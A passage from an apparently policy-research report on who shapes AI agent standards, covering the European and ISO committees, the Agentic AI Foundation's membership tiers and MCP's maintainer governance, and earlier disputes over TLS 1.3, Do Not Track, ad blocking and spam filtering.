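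Both counts could be right if they classify consultants differently. In Corporate Europe Observatory's list, 65 of the 143 people, or 45%, worked for neither companies nor consultancies. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, that share would rise to 62%. The Commission did not break down the four groups in its reply or state how many people answered the questionnaire. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so the public cannot check them.

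The status of consultants matters because they do not have to declare publicly who pays them. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. The list, like the IETF's survey, also puts sellers of AI and the firms that use it in one category, so readers cannot tell from it how many deployers take part.

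### Who has influence on the text

The number of seats does not show who writes the standards. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Another expert described a meeting where people from seven countries supported the same point and all turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation has to present the national committee's agreed position.

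These accounts come from interviews with more than ten people, several of them anonymous, and a campaign group chose whom to quote. Some of the claims are still plausible because the rules allow what they describe. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, and its employees speak as individual experts in the working groups.

Less information is available about SC 42. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, its chair in early 2025 was an executive at Huawei's research arm, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA convened some of its working groups. For ISO as a whole, the Observatory found no figures newer than a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants, academics and researchers less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3%.

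The composition of SC 42 also affects Europe. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21's remit includes identifying and adopting suitable international standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 had under development were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Six of the seven ISO/IEC texts with a named editor had an editor from a company.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows the extent and limits of this influence. A Microsoft employee edited the standard, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, at SC 42. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed for it to be used to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. The Commission decided it was unsuitable, partly because it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act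 is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights.

JTC 21 then developed its own standard, EN 18286, for this purpose. The companies did not get what they reportedly wanted, but the disagreement delayed the work by more than a year. Because the work started from an SC 42 text, European experts also had to argue for each change to it.

Small firms have also gained a strong position through Small Business Standards, which convenes the JTC 21 working group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Convening can give an organization without a vote more influence than many national delegations have, because the convenor judges when the working group has reached consensus.

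### Working in a team or alone

*Inclusive AI governance* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on interviews with experts developing standards for the AI Act and with civil society organisations. It reported that industry dominated the process, which civil society groups found time-consuming and hard to understand. It also concluded that the standards were unlikely to settle the legal and political questions that lawmakers expected them to settle.

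Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Institut Polytechnique de Paris, 2025), draws on interviews with JTC 21 experts. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money to take part.

Working in a team helps because JTC 21 has five working groups and many drafts. A company with four people can send one to each important meeting and compare notes afterwards, while a lone academic has to choose which meetings to attend. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

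Gornet also found that engineers struggled with the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights while facing pressure to deliver quickly. Gornet argues that standards bodies avoid difficult value judgements by keeping the text general. As a result, the main standard on trustworthy AI risked repeating principles already in the law. This would suit a vendor that wants flexibility, but it would do little to help a school that needs to know whether an agent's human oversight is good enough.

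In a related interview study, Gornet and Herman found that experts from different groups had different experiences but all agreed that the standards system was complex and hard to understand, and that there were too few experts on AI standards. The Commission has also blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. Reducing industry's presence could make that shortage worse unless someone paid for other experts to take part.

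Interviews can explain why people struggle to take part, but not how often each group's requests succeed. Nobody appears to have compared JTC 21's drafts with the comments on them, as Carpenter and colleagues did for American financial rules. This would be difficult because working documents must stay within the committee system and the code of conduct restricts members from revealing who said what.

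### Should the Commission write the specifications?

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not follow the request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. Companies that follow common specifications get the same presumption of compliance as those that follow a harmonised standard, while those that do not must justify their alternative as at least equivalent.

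Yeung and Shaw have argued for common specifications written under the Commission. The case is strongest where a standard involves a value judgement, such as how much risk of discrimination is acceptable, because a public authority can be held to account for that decision in ways that a private committee cannot. Member states would vote on the specifications, and EU rules on access to documents would apply to the Commission's own papers.

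In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC call for a revised EU regulation that sets limits on standardisation and divides responsibilities more clearly. The revised regulation would apply to all products, whereas common specifications are a fallback for a particular law.

The main argument against common specifications is that the Commission would need the same expertise that JTC 21 struggles to find. About a dozen officials took part in its review of all the draft standards in February 2025. They found problems with the drafts' level of detail and how they fitted together, but writing standards takes more work than reviewing them. The Commission also values standards as a record of technical practice and consensus among industry and society. Specifications that differed from international standards could raise costs for companies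 that sell in several markets.

Putting the Commission in charge of drafting would not keep large companies out of the process either. It organised the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, with independent chairs. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, but model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The providers had a good claim to be heard because the code was about their models, and companies could make the same claim about agents.

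In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It might issue guidance to fill gaps caused by the delays, and it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. The threat of replacing the standards may be useful even if the Commission never acts on it, because it gives the committee a reason to accept the Commission's comments.

Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the Ombudsman that the process was opaque and unbalanced. It wanted the Commission to apply rules similar to those for its own expert groups, including a requirement to publish members' affiliations. The Commission replied that those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that provide AI systems. That is a good objection to copying the rules in full, but it does not apply to publishing affiliations.

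The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Its decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of the standards was meaningful. It still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it did not settle whether JTC 21's membership is balanced.

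### The committees' work on agents

By December 2025, the two committees had mostly approached agents through standards for AI systems in general. That month's ETUC newsletter listed no project specifically about agents among SC 42's new ballots or JTC 21's projects. Either committee may have started one in 2026, but international standards commonly take two or three years to write, so the general standards are likely to be ready first.

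ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's 2022 standard on AI terminology, already defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. This definition is broader than those from the IETF and the US government, and would cover many systems that do not use a generative model.

Several general SC 42 projects are relevant to the business trip. Besides the logging standard and the guidance on human oversight, the committee was working on use cases for teams of people and machines, and on guidelines for AI that nudges people towards particular choices. Those guidelines could cover a hotel-booking agent that steers travellers towards certain hotels.

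JTC 21 was drafting EN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was due to go to public enquiry in January 2026. If the Commission cites it, the standard could affect agents that count as high-risk under the AI Act, such as those that screen job applicants.

The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a standard called for more detailed logs, a job applicant would have better evidence of an unfair rejection, but the employer would pay more for storage and hold more personal data about applicants. A software vendor on the committee can estimate how hard the logs are to produce, but an employer's records staff or a rejected applicant would know more about what the logs need to contain to be useful afterwards.

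## Who controls the foundation that holds the main agent protocols?

Companies that build agents did not wait for the ISO and European committees. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and other large providers adopted it within months. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. If a hotel runs one, an agent that supports MCP can search for rooms without custom code. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software kits are downloaded over 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year.

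On 9 December 2025, MCP moved to the new Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation runs the new foundation as a directed fund, CDO Magazine reported at the launch, meaning members pay for shared work and help decide how to spend the money. The foundation started with three projects: MCP, an open-source agent called goose, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving agents instructions about a software project. By October 2026 it hosted ten, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). One of them is A2A, so the foundation now hosts the two best-known agent protocols.

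### What membership buys

The Agentic AI Foundation publishes its prices and what each tier gets for them:

| Tier | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Governing Board | Working groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places) | $350,000 | One guaranteed seat each | Can chair |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate someone for a shared, elected seat | Can chair |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by headcount | None | Can chair and propose new groups |
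| Associate | Free | None, and no vote | Can take part and propose new groups |

Organisations that are not already members of the Linux Foundation pay $5,000 to $20,000 more. All eight platinum places are taken, so a new organisation cannot currently get a guaranteed seat for $350,000.

Silver dues depend on the headcount of the ultimate parent company. An independent hotel with 30 staff would pay $10,000 as a new member, while the same hotel owned by a chain with 5,000 employees would pay $95,000. Associate membership is open only to non-profits, universities and government bodies that the foundation approves. A non-profit hospital could join free but could not vote, while a family-run guesthouse would have to pay.

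The foundation's membership grew from 146 organisations in February 2026 to 190 in May, 247 in August and 305 in October. The October total includes associates, so fewer than 305 members pay. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) notes that the foundation gave two figures for new members in its latest quarter, 58 and 60.

### Who fills the seats

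The eight platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them sell AI models, cloud services or both. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and software, comes closest to being a deployer. Zhong Wu of Shopify joined the board as the gold members' representative in January, and David Nalley, a director at AWS, became its chair in February (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF’s First Quarter Success Story*).

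By then the board had appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each platinum member. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews project proposals. The board also created seven working groups, which cover agents' identity verification, accuracy, integration into company processes, commerce, security, observability (tracking what agents do), and risk management and regulatory compliance.

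These groups handle most of the questions the business trip raises, and they write proposals for the board and the Technical Committee. Members of every tier can take part, but the large companies held the chairs at the start. Nalley's post says in one place that a platinum member chairs each group and in another that the chairs come from the platinum and gold tiers.

The foundation has since widened access. In June, Pineda (2026) admitted in *A Stronger Voice* that the route from wanting to contribute to actually contributing had "stayed foggy" for members. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page now lists chairing a group as a benefit of silver membership and proposing a group as a benefit of associate membership. It listed neither in April. The current page does not list chairing a group as a benefit for associates.

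The foundation does not allocate board seats in proportion to what each tier pays. At list price, the 18 gold members that joined in February would together pay at least $3.6 million, compared with $2.8 million from the eight platinum members, yet gold members share representation on the board.

### The foundation's money and the protocol's text

The board controls the foundation's strategy, budget and membership rules, and platinum members have a direct say in which new projects the foundation accepts. The project's own maintainers, not the board, decide what goes into the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's governance page gives them that power and does not mention the board.

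Maintainers look after parts of the project, such as a software kit. Six Core Maintainers steer the specification and vote on proposals. Two Lead Maintainers appoint and remove the Core Maintainers and can veto any decision. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to these arrangements, and both a Linux Foundation company and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve them.

No company has a reserved place, and maintainers keep their roles if they change jobs. One stated reason for this system, which a Model Context Protocol proposal set up in 2025, was to prevent capture by a single organisation. The rule stops a platinum member from buying a vote on the text or replacing an employee who votes against its wishes.

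The Model Context Protocol's governance page does not limit how many voting members may share an employer, unlike the IETF's rules for the committee that selects its leaders. Both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Delimarsky, who came to Anthropic from Microsoft, became a Lead Maintainer in April 2026, when Clare Liguori of AWS became a Core Maintainer, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post. At least five of the eight people with a vote work for Anthropic, AWS or OpenAI.

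MCP also has its own working groups, separate from the foundation's seven. The difference matters to a deployer deciding where to spend its time, because the foundation's observability group can advise the board about logs, but protocol changes have to go through the MCP project. Joining an MCP group is free.

### How one change got through

People propose changes to MCP by writing a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document that the project publishes on GitHub. On 14 April 2026, Van Gent (2026) proposed retiring three features. Roots lets an agent's software specify which folders a server should work in, sampling lets a server request text from the agent's model, and logging lets a server send log messages to the agent's software.

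The logging feature mainly helps programmers find faults, so it is not an audit record that would settle a dispute about a hotel bill. According to Model Context Protocol's copy of the proposal, the feature adds work for everyone who builds a client or server, gives little value, and does a job that other channels do better. Without the feature, companies will have to arrange this kind of logging outside the protocol.

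The maintainers accepted the proposal and, on 21 May, 37 days after the proposal was created, locked the release candidate that included it, according to a post on the Agentic AI Foundation blog. The new specification came out on 28 July. The three features still work. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of deprecated features, they may be removed only in a revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

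Outsiders had their best chance to alter the change during those 37 days. The proposal was public, and the project discusses proposals in GitHub comments. A hospital's software supplier that relied on the logging feature could have asked for a longer notice period or a shared replacement. But the supplier would have had to notice the proposal in time, and a small group that included the proposal's author, Kurtis Van Gent, made the decision. Van Gent is a Core Maintainer, and the record also names him as the proposal's sponsor, the person who steers it through review.

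Large companies had another way to influence the Model Context Protocol. Three days after Van Gent's proposal, a second proposal pointed out that the project had no process for retiring features, and it led to a policy on retiring them. The second proposal mentions "large implementers" at a maintainers' meeting in New York, which suggests that the maintainers heard about their experience in person.

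GitHub keeps each proposal's comments, successive versions and final text. Researchers could therefore compare what each commenter asked for with what the maintainers adopted, as Carpenter and colleagues did for financial rules. They cannot do this for the closed committees at ISO and CEN-CENELEC.

### What an outsider would have to do now

In July 2025 anyone could start a proposal by filing an issue on GitHub, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog. The process is now more demanding. If an association of guesthouses wanted every agent to name a person or company answerable for what it does, Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* would require the association to first persuade the MCP working group that covers the subject to sponsor the idea. If no group agreed within 180 days, the proposal would become dormant. An idea outside the project's priorities would face a longer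 queue and "a higher bar".

The association would also need a working prototype, not just a design document. If it was not a member of the project's GitHub organisation, a group leader or the sponsor would have to submit the proposal on its behalf. The Core Maintainers would then decide, at a fortnightly meeting under one published version of Model Context Protocol's guidelines. The other version requires a recorded vote, open for seven days, in which more than half of all Core Maintainers must approve. The Lead Maintainers have a veto under both versions.

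None of this requires a membership fee or travel to Vienna, but it does require a programmer and the goodwill of a working group. Under a Model Context Protocol proposal, each group's leaders need the backing of two Core Maintainers or one Lead Maintainer, and are instructed to recruit members with a broad range of perspectives.

### The case for this model

The foundation's defenders can point first to its openness. The MCP specification has an open licence, so anyone can build software on it or publish a rival version. Anyone can watch the Technical Committee's fortnightly meetings, which the foundation records. MCP's rules also require maintainers to record their decisions, and the discussion behind them, on a shared chat server. JTC 21, by contrast, does not publish its members' names.

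It also works faster than the RFC process, which typically takes years. MCP Apps, which lets tools show forms and dashboards inside a conversation with an agent, came out on 26 January 2026, seven weeks after the foundation's launch. OpenAI and Anthropic built it together, partly from a community project called MCP-UI, so outsiders who write useful code can affect the result. ChatGPT, Claude and two other products soon supported it.

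Proposals need a prototype and usually a test before they become final, so the project is also less likely to publish something nobody can implement. This addresses the doubt about implementation raised at the IETF's Vienna meeting.

Companies that deploy agents have also joined the foundation. JPMorgan Chase and American Express became gold members in February, Visa and Wells Fargo followed in August (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and Royal Bank of Canada was among October's new gold members. In the February announcement, the payments company Global Payments said it wanted merchants to accept transactions from agents "without the need for complex systems and investments" (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). A guesthouse owner would want the same, so a vendor may represent its customers well on this point.

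The deployers that can vote for a board representative are mostly large financial companies. The foundation's February, May and October announcements name 29 new gold members. Three are banks or card issuers, and none mainly runs hospitals, schools, shops or hotels. A bank also sees agent payments differently from a hotel guest disputing a charge.

### Do users have any standing?

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, argue that this openness gives users little protection. They studied how earlier tools that acted for users, such as ad blockers and spam filters, came under industry control, and they see a similar pattern forming around MCP. They write that user organisations and public-interest representatives have "no formal standing" at the foundation. Affected people cannot formally contest the outcome of a proposal, and the board has no public-interest mandate.

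The foundation reserves no seat for users, consumers or workers. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, joined in May as an associate member, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). It can take part in working groups and propose new ones, but it has no vote.

However, the board has changed since the paper appeared in August. In September the Gates Foundation became the first philanthropic member and took a board seat. Matt Vasey, its senior adviser on AI strategy, holds the seat. The aim, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation*, is to bring in the needs of underserved communities and low-income countries. A public-interest organisation can therefore reach the board, but the Gates Foundation joined as a gold member, a tier with a list price of $200,000, which few consumer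 groups or unions could pay. No rule requires the board to include a public-interest member if the Gates Foundation leaves. The Future of Life Institute, a much smaller non-profit, joined as a silver member, which lets it chair a working group.

Maintainers, who hold their places as individuals, decide the text of MCP, while membership tier determines who sits on the foundation's board. Gamba and colleagues are therefore less accurate when they write that tier decides the outcomes of MCP proposals. The distinction matters less in practice, because most of the people who vote work for platinum members. Still, buying a gold membership would not give a consumer group a vote on MCP's text.

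Their point about contesting decisions largely holds. Someone whose proposal is rejected can revise it or write a competing one, and can appeal to the Core Maintainers if a working group's leader closes it. Nobody outside the project hears appeals. The criteria for accepting a proposal are a working prototype, benefit to "the MCP ecosystem", community support, and fit with the roadmap and design principles. A proposal must also describe its effects on security and existing software. None of these requirements mentions harm to users or to people outside the transaction, so a receptionist's extra work would count only if a maintainer chose to consider it. The IETF at least says it prioritizes end users, though this is advisory.

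Open code gives dissatisfied users less freedom to leave than it seems to. Anyone may run an independent MCP client, but Gamba and colleagues point out that most agents run on their providers' systems, and the providers decide which servers those agents may contact. A guesthouse that adopted a rival version of MCP might find that no popular agent could use it.

They want the foundation to give user and public-interest representatives formal standing and a way to challenge MCP decisions that harm users. They also want it to publish its budget and membership decisions, as MCP already does with its design discussions. Publishing these would take little effort. A right of challenge could slow the project, and many proposals, such as the one on logging, would interest few consumer groups. The right would matter more for changes to permissions or defaults, where a design choice determines what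 an agent can do without asking.

Gamba and colleagues leave open whom such a representative would speak for. They acknowledge that users' interests can conflict and that they do not address how to decide between them. A traveller who wants an agent to contact fifty guesthouses and a guesthouse owner who has to answer it might both count as users, and one representative would have to serve both.

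## What happened when deployers or users were missing from earlier standards?

It is too early to tell how much a bank or a guesthouse owner loses by having no part in writing agent standards. But there were similar disputes over older internet technologies, and four of those disputes are documented well enough to show who took part, what they decided and who bore the consequences.

### Banks come late to TLS 1.3

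TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, including the connection between a customer's browser and their bank. In an older method called RSA key exchange, the browser protects each session's secret with the server's long-lived key. Anyone who holds the private half of that key can read the server's traffic, including traffic they recorded months earlier. Banks gave copies of their private keys to monitoring devices inside their data centres, which decrypted a copy of the traffic and searched it for fraud or malware.

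The IETF group that wrote TLS 1.3 wanted every connection to have forward secrecy. With forward secrecy, the browser and server agree on temporary keys and then discard them, so a thief who steals the server's long-term key cannot read past sessions. According to the security company Rapid7 (2016), the group removed RSA key exchange from its draft in mid-2014. The banks asked to have it put back more than two years later.

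On 22 September 2016 Andrew Kennedy wrote to the group's mailing list on behalf of BITS, part of a trade association for about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. He explained that the law required these firms to store the communications of some employees, such as brokers, and that engineers decrypted traffic to trace faults through many layers of equipment. He thought the alternatives all had drawbacks. Supervised employees could disable monitoring software on their computers, copying the temporary key of every session would not scale on busy servers, and devices that intercept and re-encrypt traffic would add delay and risk. He asked the group to postpone its final review until someone found a workable solution.

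The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) replied that Kennedy was "a bit late to the party". The group was on its fifteenth draft and had removed RSA key exchange about a dozen drafts earlier. Rich Salz of Akamai, which delivers content for other companies' websites, denied that network operators had lacked a chance to speak. "Nothing has ever stopped them," he wrote, because they only had to join a mailing list to take part.

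Kennedy answered that the banks wanted to point out an unintended consequence for companies that run TLS inside their own networks, and were not demanding RSA back. Eric Rescorla (2016), who edited the specification, asked him to describe the banks' requirements without tying them to a particular protocol design.

Salz was right that nobody had kept the banks out, but Kennedy wrote that he had only recently learned of the change. To object in 2014, a bank would have needed someone who read the list and also knew how its fraud department worked.

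### The security case for refusing

A weaker option in the standard would probably not have stayed inside data centres. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued that public websites might turn it on, deliberately or by accident, and make it easier to snoop on billions of people. It added that banks could record what they needed on their own servers, where software can remove passwords before storing anything. Salz wrote that a company's trouble with debugging mattered very little compared with national spy agencies recording almost everyone's traffic.

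Few ordinary web users took part, but the engineers put their interests first, as RFC 8890 later advised.

The banks and their allies came back with other proposals. In November 2016, Fenter and Witty (2016), in *TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center*, asked the IETF to work with enterprises on a standard way to read their own traffic. By July 2017 the group was debating a design in which a server would reuse one supposedly temporary key for all its connections and share it with the monitoring devices. The chairs asked people to hum for or against working on the problem, as is customary at the IETF, and Housley (2017) reported that the room was evenly split.

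An even split was not enough for the banks because the draft already left out what they wanted, and the group needed rough consensus to add anything. If they had objected in 2014, the same split might have delayed the removal of RSA, although the security objections would have been just as strong.

According to the EFF, a browser could not have told the version with the reused key from the secure one. Housley and Droms (2017), in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*, tried to meet this objection by requiring both ends of a connection to opt in openly.

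The group considered it in London in March 2018, and the minutes record several objections (IETF, 2018). One participant asked how a client would know who received the key. Another warned that governments might force operators to hand over keys, and Ben Schwartz said that an attacker who broke in could copy everything crossing the network. Kathleen Moriarty asked whether the design could be restricted to connections between servers in a data centre. She was told that some companies needed it for other clients too, and an earlier speaker had given payment terminals in shops as an example. A final hum found no consensus to adopt the proposal.

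### Who paid for the decision

After the vote went against the proposal, Housley said the financial industry could try another standards body, such as the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), according to IP-Watch's *Better Cyber Security Problematic, Says US Financial Industry*. ETSI was already preparing a variant, which it announced that November as Enterprise TLS, "created by industry, for industry" (ETSI, 2018). It argued that companies mostly need to decrypt traffic when they control both ends of the connection, and that users would learn of the arrangement from the variant's certificates.

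The IETF's security directors (2018) objected to ETSI's use of "TLS" in the variant's name, which ETSI had earlier indicated it would avoid. They also said the reused key broke the assumptions behind TLS 1.3, so the variant was a different protocol. The EFF reported that ETSI then dropped "TLS" from the name.

Publishing a variant does not make anyone support it. Before the London meeting, CyberScoop quoted a technology industry representative as saying that industry groups including Microsoft, Facebook and Google had rejected the banks' proposal. He added that the banks could get what they wanted by other means but would have to build the equipment themselves.

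Deployers that relied on decryption therefore had to stay on the older TLS 1.2 or adopt TLS 1.3 and find another way to monitor their traffic, as *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Wells and colleagues, 2025) explains. The guide, from NCCoE, the NIST centre now working on agent identity, demonstrates several ways to monitor traffic, both live and afterwards, that comply with the existing standard. People from U.S. Bank, JPMorgan Chase and Blue Cross Blue Shield contributed, including Steven Fenter, who had presented the banks' case in 2016. NIST published the final version in September 2025, seven years after TLS 1.3 came out.

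The engineers who refused to change the standard were right that companies could monitor their own networks without the change. The banks also had a point, because a tested replacement took years to arrive. If the banks had explained their needs in 2014, the IETF could have kept the same protocol and others could have started working on the monitoring problem much sooner.

These deployers were also unusually well resourced. A trade association for large financial companies noticed the change two years late, and a small hospital or credit union might not have noticed it at all.

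### Do Not Track had everyone in the room

Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent each website a signal asking it not to track the user. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari introduced it between January and April 2011, and Chrome followed in November 2012, according to the technology news site LWN. The signal did not block anything itself, but only made a request, which an article on the website of Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, explained that publishers and advertising networks were free to ignore.

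The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's standards, formed a working group in September 2011 to agree on what a website should do when it received the Do Not Track signal. According to infoDOCKET's *W3C Announces First Draft of Standard for Online Privacy* (2011), early members included Adobe, Apple and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and one co-chair came from Mozilla. Advertising trade associations also took part.

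Organisers also tried to include groups with less time. W3C's *Do-Not-Track Community Group* describes how Lee Tien of the EFF started a companion group so that consumer and privacy organisations could contribute without joining calls or travelling to meetings.

The working group's members could not agree on what counted as tracking. In July 2013 the group rejected a proposal from the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents advertising trade associations. It would have limited companies' ability to keep the addresses of pages a person visited, but let them go on recording the person's presumed interests, such as travel. *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track*, by the law firm Perkins Coie (2013), reports that the group had by then spent nearly two years on the subject and held eight face-to-face meetings.

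People began to leave the working group. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and one of the most vocal privacy advocates, resigned that month because he could no longer justify "the substantial time, travel, and effort", AdExchanger's *Jonathan Mayer To ‘Do Not Track’ Working Group* reported.

The DAA left that September. In its resignation letter, which AdExchanger published in full, it complained that the group had still not defined "tracking" or the harm it wanted to prevent. It also argued that the W3C existed to settle technical questions and was unsuited to public policy. This second argument was partly fair, because engineering cannot settle how much tracking people should have to accept.

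When the W3C polled the group later in 2013, privacy advocates and advertisers both wanted the talks to end, while Microsoft wanted them to continue, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Advocates, Online Advertisers Want Online Tracking Talks To End*. Work went on for several more years. Wendy Seltzer (2018) of the W3C explained that it eventually stopped because too few sites were willing to adopt the specification and browser makers had given up developing it. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 (Jia, 2019).

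Most sites could keep tracking the people who had switched on the setting. Privacy advocates and others in the group had been able to block the advertisers' text, but they had no influence over what would happen if the talks failed. Arvind Narayanan, a privacy researcher who took part, said the talks could have succeeded only if failure would have left the advertising industry worse off. Secure Privacy, a company that sells consent software, quotes his comment on its blog.

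A law can create that pressure. California's privacy rules require many businesses to treat a later signal, Global Privacy Control, as a valid request not to sell a person's data. Crawlers can ignore the IETF's AI Preferences signal, so it is closer to Do Not Track unless copyright law makes it binding.

### Ad blocking moves into the browser

An ad blocker is a browser extension that stops pages from loading advertisements. Many relied on EasyList, a public list of advertising addresses and page elements that volunteers maintained. Anyone who disagreed with an entry could argue for a change or copy the list and run their own version. Gamba and colleagues describe how decisions made elsewhere then limited what the list could do.

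In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, which Google had co-founded with advertising trade associations and publishers, published standards for the ad formats it considered unacceptable. Neither the volunteers who ran ad-blocking filter lists nor any consumer organisation had formal representation in the coalition, and it had no independent review process. By 2019 Chrome was filtering out the unacceptable formats for all its users, whether or not they had installed an ad blocker.

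Consumers had some part in this, because the coalition based its standards on surveys of how people experienced different advert formats. Many people who would never have installed a blocker also got a less irritating web. But the people surveyed had no say in who set the threshold. The coalition set it, and Google, which sells more of this advertising than anyone else, had much of the discretion over enforcement.

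Google made the second decision alone. In 2019 it announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for Chrome extensions. Under the old rules, an extension could inspect each request a page made and cancel it. Under Manifest V3, an extension has to give Chrome its filtering rules in advance, and Chrome applies them and limits how many can be active.

Google cited security and performance. The old interface gave the same broad powers to every extension that used it, including malicious ones, and Chrome can apply a fixed set of rules more efficiently than it can run each extension's own code. Weaknesses in the filter lists supported this argument. One analysis found that about 90% of EasyList's rules for blocking page resources went unused in typical browsing, and that errors in the list could last for weeks or months.

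Extension developers disagree about how much blocking ability they lost in practice. Firefox kept the older interface, and uBlock Origin, a blocker that uses community lists, still works in full there, so the limits in Chrome come from the browser and not from any decline in the lists. Gamba and colleagues add that analysts disagree about whether the coalition's standards prepared the way for Manifest V3 or the two developed separately.

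Chrome's rules hurt users who wanted stronger blocking and the volunteers whose lists Chrome could no longer run in full. Dissatisfied users can switch browsers, which limits the harm, but switching takes more effort than editing a list and leaves Chrome's rules in place for everyone else.

Extension users could not appeal to any body outside Google, so nobody independent weighed the security gains against the loss of blocking ability. Google's interest in advertising does not prove that its stated reasons were insincere, since a browser maker with no advertising business might have made the same change.

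### Cleaner inboxes and fewer places to complain

Email filtering began with similar volunteer lists. In the 1990s and early 2000s, groups such as Spamhaus published lists of network addresses that sent spam, and anyone who ran a mail server could use them. Some lists blocked whole ranges of addresses, including those of innocent senders, a practice critics called "digital redlining". But the criteria were fairly open, there were procedures for getting off a list, and people argued about both in public forums and sometimes in court.

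From the mid-2000s, spammers switched to large networks of hijacked home computers, and simple lists could not keep up. Mail providers turned to machine learning classifiers trained on messages from many customers. Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo had the most data, so their filters improved fastest, and by the 2010s their decisions in effect determined whose mail arrived.

Industry coordination moved to M3AAWG, a working group on messaging abuse with restricted membership and private proceedings. Its members, including large providers, discussed good practice without most of the small businesses and independent mail operators whose messages spam filters screened.

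Ordinary users benefited greatly. Gamba and colleagues report that spam rates in the inboxes of major providers are now much lower than in the mid-2000s. Small senders were worse off, because they get no explanation from the classifiers when a message fails to arrive, and the open forums where they might once have objected have lost their importance. A guesthouse whose booking confirmations land in the spam folder can adjust its settings and try again, but it may never learn what it did wrong.

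Providers have a good reason to keep their criteria secret, because spammers would exploit them if they were published. Better classifiers also plausibly explain much of the improvement. Gamba and colleagues accept that their cases cannot settle whether cleaner inboxes required senders to lose an open way to object. A provider could, for example, keep its classifier private and still offer human review to senders who ask for it.

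Agents could produce the same combination. A payment service might become very good at blocking fraudulent agents while wrongly refusing a few honest ones, such as an agent a disabled customer relies on to shop. The average customer would be better off, and a measure of total fraud would show only the improvement.

### When outsiders kept a way to object

Gamba and colleagues compared ad blockers and spam filters with two other technologies, the systems that choose what people see on social media and automated investment advice. They conclude that people outside a company can organise a lasting challenge under three conditions:

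- They can observe what they need to know without the company's cooperation.
- They can apply that knowledge on infrastructure the company does not control.
- The body that makes the rules has a formal way to challenge them.

EasyList once met all three conditions. Volunteers could see which addresses served adverts, browsers let them block those addresses, and anyone could dispute an entry. Chrome's new rules weakened the second condition. Email also lost the first, because only large providers held the data that modern filters need. Social media feeds never met any of the three, since the platforms controlled the data and the ranking.

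Investment advice fared better because regulators already required firms to act in clients' interests and had public procedures for changing the rules. Even so, in 2025 the SEC withdrew its proposal to extend conflict-of-interest rules to advisers' algorithms after industry opposition. Well-resourced companies can stop a rule through the same formal process that gives outsiders a hearing.

The paper recommends keeping a record of each agent's tool calls and data flows that outside parties, including public bodies, could read. This would serve the first condition, but a record detailed enough for an auditor would also contain a lot of information about the customer.

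Industry also organised sooner around agents than it did around ad blocking or spam. EasyList had run for five years before the first industry scheme for acceptable adverts, and the open spam lists had run for eight before M3AAWG. The main agent protocol had an industry foundation about a year after its release, before users had formed habits or organisations of their own to defend.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

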